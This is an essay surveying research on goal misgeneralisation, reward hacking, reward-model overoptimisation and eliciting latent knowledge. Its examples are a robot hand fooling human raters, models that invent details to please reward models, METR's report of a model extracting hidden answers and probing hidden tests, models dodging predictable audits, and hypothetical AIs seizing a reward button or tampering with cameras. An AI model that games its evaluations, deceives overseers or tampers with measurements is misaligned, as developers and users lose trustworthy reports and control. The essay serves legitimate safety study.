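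*Minimax-regret training* instead tries to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores coins, the adversary chooses levels where the coin is out of place, so the agent gets a lot of practice on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, the policy is within the same margin of optimal on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

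They tested this in three maze games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game where cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, succeeded in every game even with 0.001%.

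In practice, a designer rarely knows the best possible score. The researchers also tried estimating it from the agent's highest score so far, but this worked badly in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely did well in the revealing levels by chance, so the estimates of regret there were too low, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. If there are no revealing levels to start with, the adversary can find them only if its edits can create them. The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in these unusual levels, which are the ones a designer is most likely to have overlooked.

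### Agents built on language models

An early language model, Gopher, made a similar mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to evaluate expressions and ask for the values of any unknown variables. When there were none, it asked a redundant question anyway. It seems to have learned to always ask something, when the intended goal was to find out any missing values.

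The evidence for more recent agents is less direct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that training on feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct instead of completing the task, and that even a small error in its goal can affect many later actions in a long task. One proposed remedy is to reward each step of an agent's reasoning, but according to the survey, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would catch an agent with the wrong objective. These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how often it occurs.

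Results from CoinRun may not carry over to language-model agents, which usually receive their tasks in words. An instruction to get the coin could make an agent learn to pursue the coin rather than another goal that fits its training equally well. A direct test would train such an agent on tasks where the instruction and some simpler goal always require the same actions, then give it tasks where they require different ones. The reward would have to be correct throughout, since otherwise the agent might have learned to do what the scoring process rewards.

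### A goal or a set of habits

One objection is that the CoinRun agent has no goal at all, so it can't have the wrong one. It may just have a habit of moving right and some reflexes for avoiding obstacles. Its behaviour at the end wall fits this well. The difference matters because an agent with a goal should find another route when the usual one is blocked, whereas an agent with a habit may keep pushing against the obstacle.

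Langosco and colleagues tried to build this distinction into their definition. They compare how probable it is that an agent's path came from pursuing a goal with how probable it is that the path came from a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. They count a low score as goal misgeneralisation only if pursuing a goal is the more probable explanation. In a simple grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test shows that the definition can work, but it doesn't establish whether the CoinRun agent has a goal.

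Brown and Young found that their agents' choices were fairly consistent. They scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. An agent with stable preferences would be this consistent, but so would an agent that simply reacted more strongly to some shapes than to others. The maze experiment is better evidence of a goal, because the mouse could often find its way to a new place when the researchers changed only the signal for where the cheese was.

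A useful test in CoinRun would be a level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end. If the agent took this route, its behavior would be hard to explain as a habit of moving right. Researchers could also put the coin and the end of the level in different directions and vary the distance to each, to see whether the agent would make a detour for either.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) suggests a way to look for goals in a critic. The method changes one thing at a time in what the agent observes and checks how the predicted reward changes. In the survival game Crafter, a visible diamond's effect on predicted reward depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. A similar test in CoinRun could show whether a coin affects the critic's prediction more when the agent can reach it. But the CoinRun critic and actor had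 learned different things, so researchers would also have to check whether the same change affects what the agent does.

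## Training on the approval of judges and tests

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

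The CoinRun agent received a correct reward that fit two goals. The robot hand's reward was sometimes wrong, because people approved of clips in which the hand held nothing. The target was gripping the object, and the correlate was a person's approval of a video.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch. People therefore compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the agent practises to raise the reward model's score. If r(A) is the total score for clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

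P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A simulated robot trained this way learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

Using a reward model saves human time, but it puts two estimates between the agent's reward and the target. The reward model estimates what a person would say, and the person estimates from a video what the hand is doing. An error in either estimate can earn the agent an undeserved reward.

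### Why labels fit the labelling process best

A year before the robot hand, Yudkowsky described the general problem as "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Suppose a person puts a glove in front of an AI system's webcam and presses a button to label it a glove. Arbital's *Task identification problem* lists two other concepts the system could learn from such labels: the person's decision to call something a glove, and anything that presses the button.

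The glove leads to the decision, and the decision leads to the button press. As in the invented count of hens, the concepts nearest to the signal fit it best. Yudkowsky imagines the person slipping on a banana peel and labeling a scarf by accident. Nothing about gloves can explain that label, but a system that has learned what makes the button go down can explain it, and might even learn to expect more positive labels when there is a banana peel on the floor.

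This danger may appear only after the system has become more capable, so early tests may not reveal it. A system that understands gloves but knows little about people has no concept of the person's decision, so it can only learn something about gloves. If it later comes to understand people, it gains that concept, which fits its old labels better.

Letting the system experiment would make matters worse. If it isn't sure whether the goal concerns gloves or the button, it can press the button with no glove in view and get a positive label, which supports the wrong answer. Yudkowsky therefore suggests having the system describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they meant. He also suggests it could stay close to the methods in its training examples, for instance by getting a strawberry from the same supermarket as the trainer did.

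Yudkowsky also suggests allowing only a simple, direct relation between the object and the label, with no path through the person's mind. But a sufficiently complicated description of the object could itself contain a model of the person. "Has the shape, colour and sheen that would convince her" is an example, even though it is formally a description of an object. He still thinks a learning algorithm might be able to prevent this, perhaps by limiting how complicated the concept of the object can become.

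The white lines in the robot hand's scene only made approval follow grasping more closely, but the agent was still learning from approval.

### What selection does to an imperfect score

Even an honest score becomes misleading when someone uses it to pick out the best answers. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus a random error, S = Q + E, where Q and E are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. For an answer that scores 4 points above average, the expected quality is

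4 × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) = 4 × ½ = 2

points above average. The other 2 points are probably luck, because an answer can reach a high score by being good or by being overrated, and the highest scorers tend to be both. If the errors varied three times as much as quality (in variance), only 1 of the 4 points would be real.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this *regressional Goodhart*, the mildest of four ways Goodhart's law can operate. Their example is choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will be worse than its height suggests, but still better than a random one. Anyone who knows how large the errors are can discount the scores to avoid disappointment, although this usually doesn't reveal a better choice.

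The calculation assumes that the errors are accidental. Suppose instead that an agent has ten hours to spend on an answer. An hour of real work adds 1 point to the answer's quality, while an hour spent making it look impressive adds 2 points to the error. An agent that wants the highest score spends all ten hours on appearance, which adds 20 points to the score and nothing to the quality. Someone who discounts the score by half, as in the first example, would still think the answer had improved by 10 points. The discount was right for accidental errors but doesn't apply to errors that somebody has worked to produce. If the impressive material also replaces something useful, the answer gets worse as its score rises.

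The agent doesn't need to understand what it is doing. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so an agent that happens to score well by moving its hand in front of the object will do so more often. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *causal Goodhart* for raising a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In *extremal Goodhart*, the usual relation between score and quality breaks down at scores far outside the normal range. In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

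As a precaution, a *quantiliser* picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction f of answers drawn from a trusted source, instead of taking the top answer. If the average error across the whole source is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% risks an expected overestimate of up to 1 point, and choosing from the top 1% risks up to 10. But somebody has to supply the trusted source and estimate c, and anyone who wants better results will be tempted to make f smaller.

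An imperfect score doesn't always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, so selection works as well as it would with perfect scores. The danger depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that optimisation can find. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt change raised the "rationale alignment" measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating vocabulary, but the system didn't identify defects any more precisely.

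### How far language models outrun their reward models

Developers also train chatbots with reward models. When the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, researchers call it *overoptimisation*. To measure it, they need a stand-in for real quality, usually a stronger "gold" model that the trained system doesn't learn from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gold score follows fairly simple formulas based on how far training has shifted a model's outputs. Larger language models gained less from this training but overoptimised by about the same amount.

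More recent systems show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a cheap AI judge decided which ones an answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much marked answers to separate test questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

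The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence. The direction of the stronger judge's curve is better evidence, because a judge that is always too strict or too generous would shift the whole curve but couldn't make it turn downwards. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become more alike and more like templates. An agent that opens every answer with a tidy list can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organised" whatever the list contains.

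Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a model's gain was real. They put the reward model's score and the gold score on a common scale and calculated

share not real = 1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in reward model's score).

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. The researchers used small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, and trained each against a reward model from its own family and one from the other. The two reward models produced opposite faults, even though they had learned from the same pool of human-style comparisons, labelled by the gold models, and each correctly predicted 79.8% of the held-out comparisons.

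| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The last column comes from questions about invented studies, laws, towns and other things, where an honest answer would be that the model can't verify them. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the language models trained with it learned to make details up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to a show of diligence, so its language models learned to explain how one might look the answer up. Two reward models can match the labels equally well and reward very different things. The pointing problem therefore arises twice, first when the reward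 model learns a concept from labels and again when an agent learns from the reward model.

Training barely changed a third fault, the language models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions from the user. Neither reward model gave noticeably lower scores to answers that did this, although the gold models did. Training increased the mistakes that raised the score, but not this one, which the reward models merely failed to penalize. Errors that an agent can increase by its own efforts differ from accidental errors in the same way.

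In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score levelled off instead of falling. They attribute this to a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. In a single exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell slightly. The 2022 scaling study found that such a penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. The penalty may therefore work mainly like stopping training early, which limits the fall in the gold score without making the reward model more accurate.

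### Repairing the judge during training

Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model has to keep learning while the agent does. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model had not been trained on the behaviour that the agent later developed. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

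Updating the reward model doesn't eliminate overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update made the reward model agree with an expert model again, but the agent overoptimised the new version within 200 training steps every time. This happened when the reward model learned only the expert's numerical scores. It was much more resistant to overoptimisation when it also learned from the expert's written comments. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

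Yang and colleagues tried to make the score less predictable by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5 in the better case. The method adds almost no overhead, but most of the decline remained.

Wang and colleagues tested random audits, in which an answer receives the gold score instead of the reward model's score, minus a fine if the reward model had overrated it by too much. They varied how often audits happened but kept the expected fine constant, so audits that were ten times as frequent carried fines a tenth as large. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, which were barely better than no audits. When they audited only answers that passed a fixed threshold for suspicion,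 slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. They describe this as a first sign that models learn to avoid audits they can predict. If this holds up, models can optimise against the audit rule too.

### Agents that cheat on tests

An automatic test removes the need to please a human judge, but a program can still pass it without doing the job, and recent agents are good at finding ways to do so. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR counted exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task had ruled out as cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its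 intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The first treats every task on which the model cheated as one it couldn't have done honestly, and the last treats them all as tasks it could have. Leaving these tasks out removes several of the longest and most informative. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, though METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

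METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models cheat less, METR would want to know whether they had become more honest or better at hiding their cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This behavior is hard to explain by an interest in the task itself. But it doesn't show that the agents wanted a high score for its own sake, since an agent may also study a scorer because it thinks its assignment is to pass the test.

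### What such training makes an agent want

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes the clearest way an agent could come to want the signal. He imagines a future AI system that learns and plans somewhat as a brain does. Its programmers connect its reward to a button on the wall and let it watch someone press the button a few times. Each press comes immediately before the reward, so the learning process credits the press, and the system ends up wanting more presses. Byrnes compares this to drug addiction, which a few doses may be enough to cause but which people don't develop just by hearing about the drug.

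For this to work, the system must already understand its surroundings and see the button, and other sources of reward must be weak or switched off. People could then get work out of it by promising to press the button, for example if it makes a billion dollars and a year of checks turns up nothing illegal. Byrnes still calls this a terrible plan, because the system would take control of the button as soon as it could and would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

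A commenter objected that addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one, and that a capable system might similarly remove its desire or turn it into something only loosely related to buttons. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have other desires, and that the programmers in his scenario would have first switched off the system's other desires. He accepted that the system might start to want other red buttons pressed, but said it would then find that those brought no reward.

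Turner, who doubts that a genome can hardwire reactions to learned ideas, also doubts that agents generally come to want reward. He thinks reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it, and that the agent's values develop from these. A system rewarded for tidying rooms might end up caring about tidy rooms, and would have no interest in a reward button it had never thought about.

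The two views partly agree, because Byrnes also expects the agent to value whatever reliably came before the reward. In his example, that is the press of a button in plain view. He describes a variant in which people hide the button, pause the system after it sends an email, read the email and deliver the reward before the system resumes. The system can then credit the reward only to sending a good email, so sending one would feel satisfying, as eating does to a hungry person. Byrnes still considers this plan unsafe, because he expects such a system to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

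The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggests another possibility, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in his work on AI systems that fake good behaviour during training. A model that already understands people could form a goal by pointing to something in its world model, such as what its trainers approve of. It wouldn't need to store a list of those things, and its idea of what its trainers want would improve as it learned more about them. But "what people approve of" can mean either the things they would endorse if they knew the facts or their act of approving, and the robot hand satisfied only the second meaning.

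The recent evidence fits different views in different cases. Wang and colleagues' language models learned to invent details or avoid questions. Training seems to have strengthened whatever earned a reward, and nothing suggests that the models had any idea of a reward model. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, so that model could have had a goal about its score. Researchers could look for such a goal by giving an agent a test with an obvious fault and a chance to report it. An agent that wants points should exploit the fault, while one that cares about the work should do the task properly even if it scores lower. An agent that wants approval should report the fault if it expects people to find out, so the experimenters would also have to vary how likely discovery seems.

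### Judging plans by a present standard

If an agent's goal is the reward signal, securing the reward button better only delays the problem. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed changing how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose a box scores the state of a room, and the agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Result | What the box will report afterwards | What the present box says about the result |
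|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | Tidy room, box intact | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the box | Untidy room, box stuck at 100 | 100 | 0 |

An ordinary reward-seeking agent judges plans by what the box will report afterwards, so it rewires the box. Dewey's *observation-utility agent*, like the agent in Demski's posts, judges plans by its current standard. It uses the box as it is now, so it tidies the room. Demski and Garrabrant note that a clever agent keeps finding ways around other attempts to stop it from seizing its reward.

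The box's contents still have to be chosen, since a box that scores camera images would still give the robot hand's trick a high score. The agent can't take the box as given, so Dewey lets it learn about the right standard over time, starting from assumptions that people have specified. If the standard is what people want, the agent has to identify people correctly. If it is only decent at recognising them, it might count something else as a person, and the original problem could return.

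An agent that identifies people correctly could still manipulate what they want. Suppose a drug would make people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy human wishes could give it to everyone, because the new wishes are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anything the designer marks as the true source of value, whether a button, a box or a person's mind, becomes worth tampering with. An agent could avoid this by judging the plan according to what people want before they take the drug. But people also learn and change their minds for good reasons, and the agent would need some way to tell such changes from manipulation.

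Changing where the feedback comes from may also help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a situation comes from that situation, so if the situation corrupts the reward, the agent has no other feedback that could expose the error. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proposed letting feedback about one situation come from another. For the robot hand, this could mean adding a second camera beside the table, which would show the gap between the hand and the object. A more capable agent might learn to deceive both cameras, unless the designers could read the hand's position from the agent's internal model.

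## Using what a model knows instead of what a sensor shows

A system that can produce a misleading picture, as the robot hand did, may also represent what is really there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores how to get at that knowledge, using the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that has to protect a diamond from thieves.

An AI system operates the vault's many devices. Its central part is a predictor, which takes the camera's recent pictures and a plan (a possible series of actions) and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate some of these predicted videos, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system chooses the plan whose predicted video scores best. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

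The plan with the best score may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on an arms race between the owner and the vault's own AI system. They argue that the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Suppose a thief is going to hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. A predictor that always expects to see the diamond would be right this time, but it would be wrong whenever such a trick failed. To be right in both cases, a predictor has to keep track of what the thief does. It then has *latent knowledge*, information that affects its predictions but doesn't appear in them.

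### Two reporters that give the same answers

The proposal is to extract this knowledge with a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" In the cases that matter most, the tampering would fool people too, so they can only label simple cases in which they understand everything that happened, including some clumsy tampering, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

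At least two kinds of reporter would get every simple case right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the variables record what is at each point in space, the translator searches them for the diamond. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond without a visible trace, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

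Training on the simple cases rewards both equally, because the people who labelled them were right. If they made any mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes, much as the invented count of hens favoured "large moving thing".

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method through a kind of game. One side proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other tries to describe a plausible situation in which that training would still produce something like the human simulator. One such situation is enough to defeat the proposal, because the researchers want a method that works however capable the system becomes.

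One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and gives the wrong answer. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore loses points, but the direct translator doesn't.

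But training could also produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would answer correctly whenever a human operator had done the tampering, so the operator's labels would exclude a simpler wrong reporter but not this one. It would fail when the AI system exploited something no person knows about, such as an obscure property of transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

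Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen tears an hour later. The predictor can work out that the diamond is gone as soon as it reaches the theft. To predict what people will believe, it has to continue until the screen tears. Designers could penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor reaches late. They could also penalise it for doing much computation of its own, so that it can't repeat the predictor's work.

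The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would then answer "safe" before the theft.

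Neither counterexample shows that the bad reporter is likely. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and in 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Whether the knowledge has to be there

The vault example assumes that a system good enough to fool the camera has a model of what goes on behind it. For agents that act, the theorem of Richens and colleagues supports a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and that succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

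√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals it can't pursue together. A competent agent usually chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice gives information about the probabilities. With enough well-chosen pairs, the observer can estimate them. If P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle 11 steps, the estimate is within about 24 percentage points of P. With 101 steps, it is within about 7.5 points.

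For a rare event with a probability of 1%, the same agent's error could be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the theorem allows its model to treat the event as impossible. An agent could therefore perform very well without knowing of an unusual way to steal a diamond. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its choices.

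The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the probabilities are fixed, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A thief who leaves with the diamond for good would break the last assumption. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its surroundings completely, but the vault is difficult because the camera doesn't show everything. The observer recovers a table of probabilities from the agent's behaviour, and this table doesn't show where in the network the diamond is represented.

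### When every measurement is wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault problem into tasks for real language models. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. In a *trusted* set, the measurements are always correct. In a larger *untrusted* set, some examples are false successes, in which every measurement is positive even though the outcome didn't happen. The model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers then try to tell real successes from false ones without using correct labels for the untrusted set.

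In the diamond task, the vault is a list in a short Python program. Two pieces of code, the protector and the robber, change the list. Three checks then measure how shiny the shiniest object is, measure how hard the hardest object is, and test whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one false success, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock, but the checks still pass because the rock is equally hard and the protector has already altered the vault to report the right shine and print the right word.

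| Task | Measurements | Example of a false success | Best result without correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness, printed contents | A rock and two altered checks | 0.93, well above simple methods |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the accounts | The AI forges the website | Above simple methods, far from perfect |
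| Changes to a text | Whether the new text has three features | Other instructions add the same features | Above simple methods, far from the ceiling |
| Computer functions | Test results | A function meant to add x and y returns 2x, and the tests use only equal numbers | No better than simple methods |

The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random real success above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling in each task is the score from training with correct labels.

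Most of the methods use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity. The most successful probe learned from failed tampering. If two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably tampered with the first two. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases in which all the checks were positive. Another probe, which scored 0.91 on the diamond task, learned to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that false successes look stranger than real ones.

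Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of these results, writing in one passage that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond task and in another that four did. They also describe the diamond task as their least realistic. The probes didn't help on the function task, which is the most like something programmers deal with today. One possible reason is that the best method needs failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, and the function and text tasks contain none.

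Some newer detectors judge an agent from the outside. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The best three scored about 0.96 and the weakest 0.82. These scores pool examples from several sources, which can inflate them, because telling an obvious cheat in one source from an obviously honest case in another counts as a success. The four stronger detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering but did worst on a small set of cases in which agents exploited their environment. Such a detector can presumably catch only tampering that it would recognise on its own, so it doesn't replace a method for finding out what the agent knows.

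### Reading the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the question included the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it included the name Bob. In arithmetic, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the models were trained to accept 14 + 23 = 47 and reject 14 + 23 = 37 when the name was Bob. The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with Bob's.

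The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained with correct labels on Alice's questions. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between Bob's answers and the truth. When it didn't also have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

Alice is always right, so during training the correct answer was always what the model was about to say, and a probe could have learned to track either. When Bob was speaking, probes in the middle layers usually still found the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer.

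This is encouraging, because none of the probes' training questions contained Bob's name. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. People know the answers to all these questions, so "what a well-informed person would say" fits the results as well as "what is true". The researchers had also taught each model both Alice's and Bob's answers. A system that had never learned to give the right answer might not hold it in a form that a probe can read so easily.

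Mallen and colleagues used the same models to test a more modest approach, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes for the vault. A detector only has to notice that the usual reason for predicting a diamond on camera no longer applies, without determining whether the diamond is there. They recorded how the probes in all layers normally responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new response was from this pattern. The distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95. Unfamiliar difficulty can't explain this, because both sets were hard. A new but legitimate way of protecting a diamond might still set off the detector.

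Later experiments trained models to hide other kinds of knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both from the model's internal activity and from its answers alone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. The technique that worked best in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it, without looking at its internal activity.

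That technique suits a model that could state the fact but has learned to withhold it. It may not help with the vault, where the system could complete the reply with what people would believe. Roger and colleagues expect questioning in general to have this problem, because no one has written text that correctly answers "Is there a diamond?" when the answer was beyond human understanding.

Two papers from 2026 try to extract more of what the model knows. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model to access and report on the model's internal states. *MechELK* looks for the activity that carries a piece of knowledge, checks that it has a causal effect, and then strengthens it to change the answer. It claims to have identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure isn't comparable with the three quarters that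 Mallen and colleagues recovered, because theirs is a share of the gap between two scores. Checking either figure requires somebody who already knows the right answers, and nobody would know them in the case of the stolen diamond.

### Making the concept itself the goal

If a network contains the concept of a safe diamond, its designers might be able to use that concept as the goal, without a reporter. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and calls it "retargeting the search". He assumes that trained systems will contain concepts that match human ones, and a general search process that finds ways to reach whatever target it has. The designers would locate both and set the concept as the search's target. If the CoinRun agent had such a search process, its designers could make it go for the coin by setting the coin as its target, whatever its training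 had made it prefer.

Researchers did something like this on a small scale when they redirected the maze-solving mouse by changing one number in its network. But the mouse was still drawn to the corner, so the network had no single target to replace.

Commenters on Wentworth's post raised a similar objection. One pointed out that a chess program searches through possible moves but also relies on stored endgames and shortcuts that are useful only for winning. These would no longer help if someone redirected the program towards having as many pawns as possible. Another commenter suggested that a capable system might compare just ten plans. Most of its skill would then lie in generating those plans, and the part that generates them would still serve the old goal.

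Wentworth replied that many shortcuts are useful for many goals in the same environment. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful first estimate wherever one wants to go. He also pointed out that people take on new tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. When a search process breaks a task into smaller ones, he would replace only the goal of the whole task and let the system set the smaller tasks' goals as before. Which side is right depends on how future systems turn out to work.

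Even if the replacement works, designers still have to choose a target. Wentworth expects that they would have to describe it in the system's own concepts, and guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". Designers would probably have to repeat the procedure while the system was still learning, before it became capable of pursuing a wrong goal. He wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. According to *the pointer resolution problem*, the system's concept of the target may also be vague, because nothing in training required a precise one. For example, a vault system that had never encountered fakes would not have needed to distinguish a diamond from a good copy.

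### Rewarding what a probe reads

A method that doesn't require finding a search process is to train the agent in the usual way, but reward it when a probe, rather than a camera, indicates that the diamond is safe. Whether this improves the agent's behaviour depends on how the easiest honest plan compares with the easiest way to mislead the probe.

Suppose that actually protecting the diamond works 30% of the time, and that tampering always produces the right picture. If the reward depends on the camera, the agent gets more reward by tampering. At one setting, Roger and colleagues' best probe accepted 3.8% of the false successes on the diamond task. If the reward depended on that probe instead, tampering would be rewarded about 4% of the time. The agent would then get more reward by protecting the diamond, and training should make it better at doing so.

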